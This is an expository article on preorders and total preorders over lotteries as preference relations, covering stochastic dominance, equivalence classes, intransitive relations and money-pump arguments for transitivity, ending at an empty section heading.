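# Preorders and total preorders over lotteries as preference relations

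## Lotteries, and why preferences are stated over them

In decision theory, a preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether an agent (a person, firm or machine) considers the first at least as good as the second. When the agent is uncertain what its choice will lead to, its options are *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over possible outcomes. A *preorder* is a preference relation that is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). A *total preorder* is a preorder in which, for any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.

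Economists usually assume a total preorder and then add conditions until they can rank lotteries by expected utility, a probability-weighted average of numbers assigned to the outcomes. Whether an agent with gaps in its preferences is making a mistake is disputed. More recently, computer scientists have used the same relations to specify what a learning system should achieve. Ranking outcomes seems a simpler starting point than ranking lotteries, and it would be enough for an agent with perfect knowledge.

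### Where a ranking of outcomes runs out

An *outcome* is one of the things that may happen, described fully enough to include whatever the agent cares about. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, from a work on the method of economics, illustrates why the description has to be full. Few people could say whether they prefer a cup of coffee to a bottle of beer without knowing the circumstances, but most could say which they prefer at seven in the morning with cereal, or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Outcomes are also defined so that exactly one of them occurs.

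An agent that knows what each of its actions will lead to needs only a ranking of outcomes. It picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. Most agents don't know what their actions will lead to. The same chapter gives the example of Amy, who meets a lost dog and could try to return it. If she tries, she gives probability 0.6 to getting the dog home, 0.3 to its running away without biting her, and 0.1 to its biting her and then running away. Suppose she ranks the outcomes in that order, and that if she walks on, the dog stays lost and she stays unbitten, which is as good to her as the dog's running away without a bite. Approaching the dog could then turn out better or worse than walking on, and her ranking doesn't specify how large a risk of a bite she would accept to get the dog home. She will walk on if she minds a bite far more than she cares about the dog, even though a bite is unlikely,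 and approach if she cares a good deal about the dog. Both attitudes fit the same ranking of outcomes, so she needs to compare two distributions, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over the three outcomes and one that gives the middle outcome for certain.

### Three lotteries

A *lottery* assigns each outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, write Dist(X) for the set of all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes X. Let X contain three outcomes, *worst*, *middle* and *best*, and suppose the agent prefers best to middle and middle to worst. The examples throughout use the following three lotteries.

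| Lottery | worst | middle | best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A *sure outcome*, which economists call a degenerate lottery, is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. For example, getting *middle* for certain is (0, 1, 0). Sure outcomes let one theory cover both certainty and risk, because the agent's preferences over lotteries include its ranking of outcomes, here (0, 0, 1) over (0, 1, 0) over (1, 0, 0).

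That ranking does not determine whether A or B is better. Compared with B, A offers a better chance of *best* (0.5 against 0.3) but twice the chance of *worst* (0.2 against 0.1). We can compare the lotteries by assigning numbers to the outcomes and averaging them, but any numbers that rise with the ranking express it equally well, since a ranking fixes only order. If *worst* is 0, *middle* is 0.5 and *best* is 1, the average is 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B. Raising *middle* to 0.9 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but the averages become 0.77 for A and 0.84 for B, so B now has the higher average.

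Rules that use no numbers except the probabilities can disagree about which lottery is better. One such rule picks the lottery whose most probable outcome ranks highest. It favours A, because *best* is the most likely result of A and *middle* is the most likely result of B. Another rule minimises the probability of *worst*, and it favours B. Both rules respect the ranking of outcomes, but each is already a way of ranking lotteries, which the agent would have to get from something other than its ranking of outcomes.

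C is an easier case. Moving a probability of 0.1 from *worst* to *middle* turns A into C, and moving 0.2 from *middle* to *best* turns B into C. *Preferences and Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists the principle, called substitutability, that replacing an outcome in a lottery with one at least as good cannot make the lottery worse. An agent who accepts this principle must consider C at least as good as both A and B. Even here, the agent needs a principle about lotteries in addition to its ranking of outcomes, and substitutability does not determine how A compares with B.

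### Mixtures, and lotteries inside lotteries

Lotteries can be combined, but outcomes generally cannot. For lotteries A and B and a probability p, the *mixture* pA + (1-p)B is the lottery that runs A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define it by sampling this way, where outcomes are histories of what an agent observes and does. Colaço Carr and colleagues define it arithmetically, giving each outcome x the probability pA(x) + (1-p)B(x).

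Take a fair coin, so that p = 0.5, with A on heads and B on tails:

- *worst*: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15
- *middle*: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45
- *best*: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40

The mixture is (0.15, 0.45, 0.40). Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes in the same sense. The conditions that lead from a total preorder to expected utility all concern mixtures, so later sections will use this operation often.

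The coin toss has two stages, while the lottery (0.15, 0.45, 0.40) has one. A *compound lottery* is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries, and the theory treats it as identical to the single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The textbook lists this as an axiom called decomposability, nicknamed "no fun in gambling". The economics chapter calls it the reduction postulate and treats it as a rule for when two descriptions refer to the same lottery. Bowling and colleagues and Colaço Carr and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they define preference relations over distributions, and the two-stage and one-stage gambles are the same distribution.

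A compound lottery is easy to reduce wrongly. In the chapter's example, Peter faces a gamble that starts with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, he rolls a die and wins $7 on a six and $1 otherwise. If it lands tails, he draws from an urn with three red balls and one white, winning $7 on red and losing $1 on white. Multiplying along the branches gives $7 with probability 1/12 + 3/8 = 11/24, $1 with probability 5/12, and a loss of $1 with probability 1/8. The chapter instead replaces each inner gamble with its average payout, which gives $2 or $5 with equal chances. This is a different lottery, since it never pays $7 and never loses money. An agent could treat the two as interchangeable only if it cared about nothing but the average payout within each branch. Few people care only about averages when the sums are large. As the textbook notes, most would rather have a million dollars than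 an even chance of two million or nothing.

A fair objection to this identification is that somebody who enjoys suspense may prefer two draws to one with the same final chances, and that doesn't seem irrational. The textbook's answer is to include the taste for gambling in the description of the outcomes, so that winning $7 after an exciting draw and winning $7 without one are different outcomes. This keeps the theory intact, but it makes the set of outcomes larger and the lotteries harder to write down. Another option in the chapter is to accept that the theory covers only agents, or occasions, for which the process of gambling makes no difference.

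### A relation first, and numbers afterwards

A *binary relation* on a set X is a set of ordered pairs of members of X. The notation A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", and the preference relation is the set of all pairs (A, B) for which A ≽ B. The order within a pair matters, since the relation can contain (A, B) without containing (B, A).

The three lotteries A, B and C form nine ordered pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations on them. The relation containing (A, A), (B, B), (C, C), (C, A) and (C, B) describes an agent that ranks C above A and B but does not compare A with B. Adding (A, B) gives an agent that also ranks A above B. Many of the other 510 relations, such as the empty one, would be odd preferences, and the definitions of preorder and total preorder pick out the better-behaved ones. There are infinitely many lotteries over three outcomes, so a relation on all of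 them has to be given by a rule rather than a list of pairs. One crude rule is that a lottery is ≽ another whenever it gives at least as large a chance of *best*. This rule ranks A above B and treats A and C as equally good.

Numbers are easier to work with than a set of pairs, and for a long time economists began with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they assumed that people seek pleasure, and a preference for X over Y meant that X yielded more of it. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure such quantities, and that social scientists should therefore confine themselves to comparisons. That made preference the basic notion. When utility functions came back, they were built to represent preferences, and "utility" no longer referred to pleasure. On this account, an option's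 utility only marks its place in the agent's ranking, so a banana's greater utility doesn't explain why a person prefers it to an apple.

The other reason is generality, which matters more for the study of preorders. Any numerical goal yields a relation. Colaço Carr and colleagues start from an arbitrary performance function φ, which gives each lottery a number, and let A ≽ B hold exactly when φ(A) ≥ φ(B). But not every relation comes from such a function. Any two real numbers can be compared, so φ cannot produce a relation that contains neither (A, B) nor (B, A). A theory that began with numbers would therefore rule out, without argument, agents with gaps in their preferences.

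Preference relations need not be treated as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two approaches. One can take utilities and probabilities as basic and ask what they require an agent to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utility and probability functions from them. A philosopher who thinks that agents really value things to various degrees may well favour the first approach. But she still needs to know which relations her numbers can represent, so she has to describe those relations without presupposing the numbers.

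The practice of stating preferences over lotteries owes most to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. The idea of expected utility was much older. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* says their hypothesis is formally identical to that of the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and that they contributed the attempt to axiomatize it in terms of preferences over lotteries. Frank Ramsey had developed formal tools for a similar purpose in 1926.

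### What "prefers" can mean

The definitions so far allow several readings of A ≽ B. As a judgement, A ≽ B means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B, taking into account everything it considers relevant. As a disposition to choose, it means that the agent would be willing to take A if it could have either. As a designer's specification, it means that whoever builds or trains the agent wants it to treat A as at least as good as B.

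The encyclopedia's entry on preferences and the economics chapter both favour interpreting preferences as judgements. The choice-based interpretation goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to free economics from unobservable mental states. The chapter's counterexample is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She was alive and he could have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping. But he chose death because he falsely believed she was dead. Choices therefore reveal preferences only when combined with assumptions about what the chooser believes.

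Lotteries raise a further difficulty for Samuelson's reading. Someone who holds A prefers *best* to *worst*, but she cannot choose which of the three outcomes A will produce. A defender can reasonably answer that she would choose *best* if offered the two as sure outcomes. But hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than judgements, and the point of the reading was to rely on what can be observed.

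A designer's specification can differ more obviously from the other two. Bowling and colleagues distinguish preferences held by the learning agent from preferences held by a designer, which the agent is meant to pursue. In the designer's case, an agent that acts against the relation may have learned to pursue something else, without being inconsistent or confused about its own aims.

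## Preorders: weak preference, strict preference and equivalence

A relation ≽ on lotteries can represent judgements, dispositions to choose or designers' specifications. It is a preorder if it is reflexive (A ≽ A for every lottery A) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). Colaço Carr and colleagues state the same conditions but write the better lottery on the right.

Reflexivity is close to a convention, since a lottery can hardly fail to be as good as itself. Transitivity substantively restricts an agent's preferences, and philosophers dispute it.

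Small relations are easy to check by hand. The earlier relation on A, B and C, which contains (A, A), (B, B), (C, C), (C, A) and (C, B), is reflexive because it contains each lottery paired with itself. Transitivity can fail only where one pair ends with the lottery that another pair begins with. Here every such chain includes a lottery paired with itself, so transitivity requires no further pairs, and the relation is a preorder. If we replace (C, B) with (A, B), transitivity fails, because the relation then contains (C, A) and (A, B) but not (C, B). The empty relation is transitive, since it has no chains to check, but it isn't reflexive. Of the 512 relations on three lotteries, 64 are reflexive, and 29 of those are also transitive.

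### What follows from weak preference

For any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B either holds or fails, and so does B ≽ A. That leaves four cases.

| | B ≽ A holds | B ≽ A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A ≽ B holds | A ∼ B (equivalence) | A ≻ B (strict preference for A) |
| A ≽ B fails | B ≻ A (strict preference for B) | A ⋈ B (incomparability) |

Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) use the symbol ⋈ for incomparability in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021), a paper on formal languages for recording preferences, distinguishes the same four cases. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a machine-checked proof of the expected utility theorem, defines strict preference and indifference (its word for equivalence) in the same way. It lists only three cases because its axioms include totality.

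The table defines the other relations using only ≽, so their properties must follow from the reflexivity and transitivity of ≽, and the proofs are short.

Strict preference is irreflexive, meaning that A ≻ A never holds. If it did, A ≽ A would both hold and fail.

Strict preference is also transitive. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, then A ≽ B would give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A ≻ C.

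The relation ∼ is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It is reflexive because A ≽ A implies A ∼ A. It is symmetric because swapping A and B leaves the definition of A ∼ B unchanged. It is transitive because if A ∼ B and B ∼ C, applying the transitivity of ≽ once in each direction gives A ≽ C and C ≽ A, so A ∼ C.

If A ≻ B and B ∼ C, then A ≻ C. Transitivity gives A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, it would combine with B ≽ C to give B ≽ A, which contradicts A ≻ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls this property PI-transitivity, from "preference" and "indifference", and calls its mirror image (if A ∼ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C) IP-transitivity.

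Galaabaatar and colleagues combine the two under the name semi-transitivity and use it as a much weaker substitute for full transitivity. An agent with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A satisfies semi-transitivity trivially, because no two different lotteries in the cycle are equivalent.

In a preorder, equivalent lotteries are interchangeable in every comparison. If a traveller strictly prefers the train to the bus and considers the bus and the coach equally good, she strictly prefers the train to the coach. Likewise, if A and B are incomparable and B ∼ C, then A and C are incomparable, because A ≽ C would imply A ≽ B, and C ≽ A would imply B ≽ A.

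### First-order stochastic dominance

*First-order stochastic dominance* is a preorder on all lotteries over a given set of outcomes that depends only on the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as large a chance of that outcome or something better. The chance of *worst* or better is always 1, so with three outcomes only two chances matter. The table gives them for A, B and C, and for a fourth lottery D with probabilities (0.3, 0.1, 0.6).

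| Lottery | chance of *middle* or better | chance of *best* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 |

C is at least as high as A in both columns and higher in the first, so C ≻ A. C is also at least as high as B in both columns and higher in the second, so C ≻ B. A and B are incomparable because A is more likely to give *best* but B is less likely to give *worst*. Substitutability gave the same results for C because one lottery dominates another exactly when we can turn the second into the first by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones.

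Dominance is a preorder because it compares numbers by "at least as large" in every column, and that comparison is reflexive and transitive.

Statisticians usually define dominance using the cumulative distribution function instead, which gives the probability of a result no higher than a given level. *Betting on Bets* (2026), which develops statistical tests for dominance, takes this approach. The dominating distribution has the lower function everywhere, and two distributions are incomparable whenever their functions cross. For A, the probability of *worst* is 0.2 and the probability of *middle* or worse is 0.5, while for B these are 0.1 and 0.7. A's function is higher than B's at *worst* and lower at *middle*, so the functions cross and A and B are incomparable.

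The same paper contrasts dominance with ranking by averages. A dominating lottery never has the lower average, but a lottery with a higher average doesn't always dominate. For example, A has a higher average than B when *middle* is worth 0.5, yet A does not dominate B. Dominance requires only an order on the outcomes, not numerical values, but unlike ranking by averages, it leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked.

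Dominance can compare any two lotteries over the same two outcomes, since all that matters is the chance of the better one. With three outcomes, some pairs are incomparable, such as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (Fried, 2019) gives this example. Its main result is that two lotteries over m outcomes, drawn uniformly at random, are comparable with probability 2/m, which is two thirds for three outcomes and one fifth for ten. The options an agent faces aren't uniform random draws, so the formula doesn't predict how often a real decision will involve incomparable options. But it does suggest that an agent with many possible outcomes needs more than dominance to choose between lotteries.

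Fried also considers the monotone likelihood ratio order, a stricter test that can leave far more pairs of lotteries incomparable. It ranks one lottery above another if the probability of each outcome under the first, divided by its probability under the second, never falls as the outcomes get better. For C against A, the ratios are 0.5 for *worst*, about 1.33 for *middle* and 1 for *best*. The ratio rises and then falls, so C and A are incomparable. C and B are also incomparable, as are A and B. Two random lotteries over m outcomes are comparable in this order with probability 2/m!, which is one third for three outcomes and one sixtieth for five.

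### Gaps do not chain together

Equivalence is transitive, but incomparability need not be. D is incomparable with both A and C because it has a larger chance of *best* than either, and also a larger chance of *worst*. If incomparability were transitive, A and C would be incomparable too, but C dominates A.

A simpler argument shows that incomparability isn't transitive in any preorder with a pair of incomparable lotteries. Incomparability is symmetric, so if A is incomparable with D, then D is incomparable with A, and transitivity would make A incomparable with itself, which reflexivity rules out. The example with A, C and D is more informative because it shows that transitivity can fail even when all three lotteries are different.

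All lotteries equivalent to D stand at the same level, but lotteries incomparable with D may be better or worse than one another, so incomparability with D does not define a position in the ranking.

### Classes of equivalent lotteries

Because equivalence is an equivalence relation, it divides the lotteries into classes. The class of A, written [A], contains every lottery equivalent to A, and each lottery belongs to exactly one class. We can then compare classes by letting [A] ≽ [B] whenever A ≽ B. It doesn't matter which members we pick, because if A′ is in [A] and B′ is in [B], then A′ ≽ A, A ≽ B and B ≽ B′, so A′ ≽ B′.

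The relation between classes is a *partial order*, which is a preorder that is also antisymmetric. *Antisymmetry* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ A, then A = B. The classes satisfy this because if [A] ≽ [B] and [B] ≽ [A], then A ∼ B, so [A] and [B] are the same class. Incomparable lotteries belong to incomparable classes, so grouping lotteries into classes does not remove incomparability.

Grouping equivalent lotteries into classes can greatly simplify a preorder. For example, the crude rule from the previous section ranks lotteries by their chance of *best*. A and C both give *best* a probability of 0.5, so they are in the same class, while B is in the class of lotteries that give *best* a probability of 0.3. There is one class for each number between 0 and 1, and the classes are in the same order as the numbers.

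McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that the classes can also inherit the mixing operation. They assume two-way independence, which they call strong independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1-p)C ≽ pB + (1-p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equivalent one then gives an equivalent mixture, so whole classes can be mixed. Under the crude rule, an even mixture of the 0.5 class and the 0.3 class is the 0.4 class. They remark that the classes are all one needs for many purposes, although they keep the original lotteries in their own theorems.

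We don't require preferences to be antisymmetric from the start, because even stochastic dominance is antisymmetric only when no two outcomes are equally good. Both *Betting on Bets* and the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) call dominance a partial order, since without ties, two lotteries with the same chances in every column give each outcome the same probability and so are the same lottery. If there were a fourth outcome exactly as good as *middle*, moving probability between the two would change the lottery without changing any of the chances that dominance compares. Dominance would then be a preorder but not a partial order.

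If all preferences had to be antisymmetric, no agent could find two different lotteries equally good. That would rule out anyone who cares only about the chance of *best*. It would also rule out the agents economists usually study, who rank lotteries by expected utility, whenever there are three or more outcomes. If *middle* has utility 0.5, for example, getting *middle* for certain has the same expected utility as an even chance of *worst* and *best*. Other utilities would produce different ties, but there would always be some, because lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle and those with the same expected utility lie along a line across it.

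### Preorders and their neighbours

Authors use different names for these relations, so it is safer to identify a relation by its properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Amartya Sen, lists "quasi-order" as another name for a preorder, and "weak ordering" and "complete quasi-ordering" as names for a total preorder. It also lists "complete ordering" as a name for a total order, which allows no ties. The last column of the table gives the number of relations of each kind on three labelled items, where "labelled" means that ranking x above y and ranking y above x count as different relations.

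| Kind of order | Relation | Conditions | Number on three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | ≽ | reflexive, transitive | 29 |
| Partial order | ≽ | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric | 19 |
| Total preorder | ≽ | reflexive, transitive, total | 13 |
| Total order | ≽ | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric, total | 6 |
| Strict weak order | ≻ | asymmetric and transitive, and "neither is better" is also transitive | 13 |
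| Semiorder (on a finite set) | ≻ | for some assignment of numbers, A ≻ B exactly when A's number exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold | 19 |

Antisymmetry excludes the 10 preorders with a tie between different items, and totality excludes the 16 with an incomparable pair. Only three preorders have both a tie and an incomparable pair. In each of them, two items are equivalent and the third is incomparable with both. So, at least on three items, most of the preorders that totality excludes (13 of the 16) have no ties.

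A strict weak order is the strict part of a total preorder. *Asymmetry* means that A ≻ B and B ≻ A never both hold. A total preorder has no incomparable pairs, so two items are equivalent whenever neither is better. We can therefore recover the whole relation from its strict part, which is why both rows show 13.

Semiorders describe an agent that notices only differences above a certain size. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced them in 1956 as a model of human preference. Suppose *middle* is worth 0.5, so that B, A and C are worth 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 on average, and the agent notices only differences above 0.07. It strictly prefers C to B, but has no strict preference between C and A or between A and B. We cannot call both of those pairs equivalent and still have a preorder, because transitivity would then make C and B equivalent. If we call both pairs incomparable, the relation is a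 preorder, but not a total one.

Every strict partial order (an irreflexive and transitive relation) on three items is a semiorder, so there are 19 of each. On four items, there are 219 strict partial orders but only 183 semiorders. For example, a semiorder cannot contain a chain A ≻ B ≻ C with a fourth item unrelated to all three. A's number must exceed C's by more than two thresholds, so no fourth number can be within one threshold of both. Stochastic dominance allows this pattern because it compares several chances at once instead of a single number.

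### Starting from strict preference

Strict preference (≻) contains less information than weak preference (≽), though it may seem the more natural starting point because choosing one thing over another looks like better evidence of ≻ than of ≽. If A and B are the only lotteries, an agent who finds them equivalent and an agent who cannot compare them both have no strict preferences. The 29 preorders on three lotteries have only 19 different strict parts.

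The missing information can matter for behaviour. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008), a work on decisions with imprecise probabilities, ties indifference between two gambles to a disposition to exchange each for the other, or something very close to it. Incomparability implies no disposition. When an agent strictly prefers neither gamble, ≻ alone does not determine whether the agent is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable.

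The usual remedy is to add an axiom. *Minimal conditions for parametric continuity of a utility representation* (2015) gives the standard conditions when ≻ is the primitive relation as asymmetry and *negative transitivity*, which requires that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C both fail, then A ≻ C fails. "Neither is better" then becomes an equivalence relation, and weak preference is the union of ≻ and this equivalence relation. But negative transitivity excludes agents with gaps like those in stochastic dominance, where C ≻ D and D ≻ A both fail, yet C ≻ A holds.

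Economists often claim that it doesn't matter whether weak or strict preference is taken as primitive, because weak preference is total and transitive if and only if strict preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objects that the proof links the two relations by a definition that already implies totality. Suppose A ≽ B is defined to mean that B ≻ A fails. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A holds, so by asymmetry A ≻ B fails, which means that B ≽ A holds. At least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A therefore holds for any agent whose strict preference is asymmetric. With a weaker link, the two relations are no longer interchangeable, and Rechenauer takes this as a reason to treat weak preference as more fundamental. The argument seems right for anyone who wants to leave totality open, though someone who already accepts totality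 can start from ≻ without losing anything.

An irreflexive relation never relates an option to itself, so it cannot meet the usual definition of totality, which requires every pair, including A with A, to be related in at least one direction. Gay and Modica (1988), in *Complete Irreflexive Preferences*, proposed a replacement definition that depends only on the structure of the preference relation. An earlier definition by Truman Bewley also depended on the topology of the set of options, which roughly specifies which options are close to one another.

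We can recover some equivalences from ≻ by checking how two options compare with other options. *Internal structure and analytical representation of preference relations* (2023) calls two options indifferent when neither is strictly better, and uses indifference to define a narrower relation, equipotency. Two options are equipotent when every option indifferent to either one is also indifferent to the other. Equipotency is always an equivalence relation, and it coincides with indifference exactly when indifference is transitive.

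Whether two lotteries are equipotent depends on which other lotteries are in the set. Suppose that A, B, C and D are the only lotteries and that ≻ is strict dominance. C is better than both A and B, and D is neither better nor worse than either, so A and B are equipotent even though dominance leaves them incomparable. If we add the lottery (0.2, 0.35, 0.45), they are no longer equipotent, because A dominates it and B doesn't. The method can distinguish equivalence from incomparability when the set of lotteries is rich enough, but with only a few lotteries it may classify incomparable lotteries as equivalent.

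Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, examines another definition of weak preference, which he and Tsogbadral Galaabaatar proposed in 2010. This definition also distinguishes indifference from incomparability, and it agrees with the customary definitions whenever preferences are complete.

A more direct solution is to take both ≻ and ∼ as primitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "better" and "equal in value to" as the two fundamental comparative concepts, and defines A ≽ B as "A ≻ B or A ∼ B". Two lotteries are then incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal in value. This approach keeps all the information in ≽ but requires extra conditions: strict preference must be asymmetric, equivalence must be reflexive and symmetric, and no pair of lotteries may satisfy both relations. When ≽ is the only primitive, these conditions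 follow from its reflexivity and the definitions of ≻ and ∼. The encyclopedia starts from weak preference simply because it is more convenient.

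## Transitivity: the arguments for it and relations that lack it

Stochastic dominance is transitive but leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. A natural rule that ranks every pair, but isn't transitive, sets A ≽ B whenever an independent draw from A is at least as likely to beat a draw from B as to lose to it. Like dominance, this rule needs only the probabilities and an order on the outcomes, and it agrees with dominance whenever one lottery dominates the other. Dominance doesn't rank the earlier examples A = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but this rule gives A ≻ B because A beats B with probability 0.38 and loses to it with probability 0.27.

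The relation is reflexive, because two independent draws from the same lottery are equally likely to win. It is total, because for any two probabilities, one is at least as large as the other. It is also transitive over three outcomes, but transitivity can fail with more. Each of the following lotteries pays one of three dollar prizes with equal probability.

| Lottery | Prizes | Winning pairs, out of nine |
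|---|---|---|
| E | 2, 4, 9 | against F: 2 over 1, 4 over 1, 9 over 1, 6 and 8 |
| F | 1, 6, 8 | against G: 6 over 3 and 5, 8 over 3, 5 and 7 |
| G | 3, 5, 7 | against E: 3 over 2, 5 over 2 and 4, 7 over 2 and 4 |

Each lottery beats the next with probability 5/9, so E ≻ F ≻ G ≻ E. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, call this the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox.

An agent can't use the rule to choose among the three lotteries. None is best, meaning at least as good as both of the others, because each is worse than one of the others. For the same reason, none is maximal, meaning that the agent strictly prefers nothing to it. Ranking by average payout would allow the agent to pick any of them, since all three pay $5 on average and are therefore equivalent.

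The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from cases like this that preferences should be transitive because they should guide choice, and cyclic preferences can't. It also gives a reply, similar to the earlier objection to Samuelson, that people have real preferences between things they never get to choose between. That reply doesn't help much with E, F and G, because an agent could well be asked to choose between them. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued instead that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. But the rule behind E, F and G is intelligible, so Davidson's argument shows at most that the relation should be called something other than preference.

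### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to end up with what it already had. Suppose an agent follows the rule above and holds E. A dealer offers G in exchange for E and 10 cents. Taking 10 cents off each of G's prizes changes none of the nine comparisons, because prizes in different lotteries differ by at least a dollar. The agent therefore still prefers G and accepts the trade. It then swaps G for F and F for E, paying 10 cents each time. It now holds E again but has 30 cents less, which is worse by its own rule. Seventeen rounds cost $5.10, more than E pays on average.

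The argument has four premises about the agent:

- It will pay something to swap a lottery for one that it strictly prefers.
- It judges each offer by itself, without committing to a plan.
- It doesn't foresee later offers.
- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is or was available.

An agent may be unwilling to pay for something it strictly prefers. If it always puts money first and uses other considerations only to break ties, it may strictly prefer one stamp to another and yet not give a cent for it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that whoever strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and that the payment can be a loss in anything the agent cares about, such as a small crease in the stamp. The argument needs only one round of the pump. A pump that runs forever also needs the agent to keep paying however much it has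 already paid, according to the encyclopedia.

The premise about foresight has drawn the most criticism. If the agent knows the three offers in advance, it can work backwards from the last. It would trade F for E at the end, so trading G for F would leave it with E and 30 cents less than it started with. It prefers to keep G, so it stops after the first trade and avoids exploitation, having paid 10 cents for a lottery that it prefers to E.

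Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a different sequence of offers. The agent holds E and knows everything that will happen. The dealer first offers to let it keep E for a 10-cent fee, with no further offers. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers to swap F for E for free. If it refuses again, the dealer offers to swap G for E, also for free. The agent would accept the last offer, since G ≻ E. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between F and G, and it would take F. At the first offer it is choosing between F and E less 10 cents, and it prefers E less 10 cents. So the agent pays to keep E, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. By the same reasoning, with steps of one cent and about a hundred million offers, the agent gives up $1,000,000.02 at the start.

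*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) also described a scheme that exploits agents who reason backwards, but it worked only if the agent trusted its own future rationality even after choosing irrationally. The newer pump avoids this requirement because the dealing ends once the agent accepts an offer. Suppose that refusing the fee is rational. Then the agent is still choosing rationally when it reaches the second offer, F. If refusing F were also rational, the agent would expect to take G next. But it prefers F to G, so refusing F isn't rational and it takes F. Since it prefers E less 10 cents to F, refusing the fee wasn't rational either. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty answers the foresight objection with dominance reasoning instead, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find less satisfactory.

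An agent could also escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. That seems too weak to save the money-pump argument, because if rationality merely permits resoluteness, some rational agents with cyclic preferences will never lose money. Gustafsson relies on the stronger principle that what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. An agent that prefers G to E then has no reason to refuse G at the last offer, whatever it planned earlier. Anyone who thinks that a past plan can itself be a reason will reject this principle, and with it this argument for transitivity.

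The last premise, that preferences don't vary with the menu, has a familiar kind of counterexample. Someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefer mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Gustafsson accepts these preferences but denies that they form a cycle, because staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes. If every difference in the menu made a new outcome, no pattern of choice could count as irrational, so he treats two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. He denies that an agent could rationally care whether a soured E was chosen when the original E was available. This criterion is reasonable, but it makes the pump depend on a prior judgement about what agents may rationally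 care about.

Few people ever meet such a dealer. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on luck. He isn't claiming that cycles are likely to be costly.

Even if we grant all its premises, the standard money pump excludes only cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that this falls short of transitivity. Suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C. If preferences are total, then C ≻ A, though the other two preferences may be equivalences. In an exercise on this case from Schulte's lecture notes, *Rational Preferences*, the agent pays $1 to swap A for C, then swaps C for B and B for A at no charge. But an agent that finds C and B equivalent may decline to swap them. Mongin describes a 2010 extension by Gustafsson that replaces the three options with lotteries and applies a dominance principle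 to them.

### Long series of small steps

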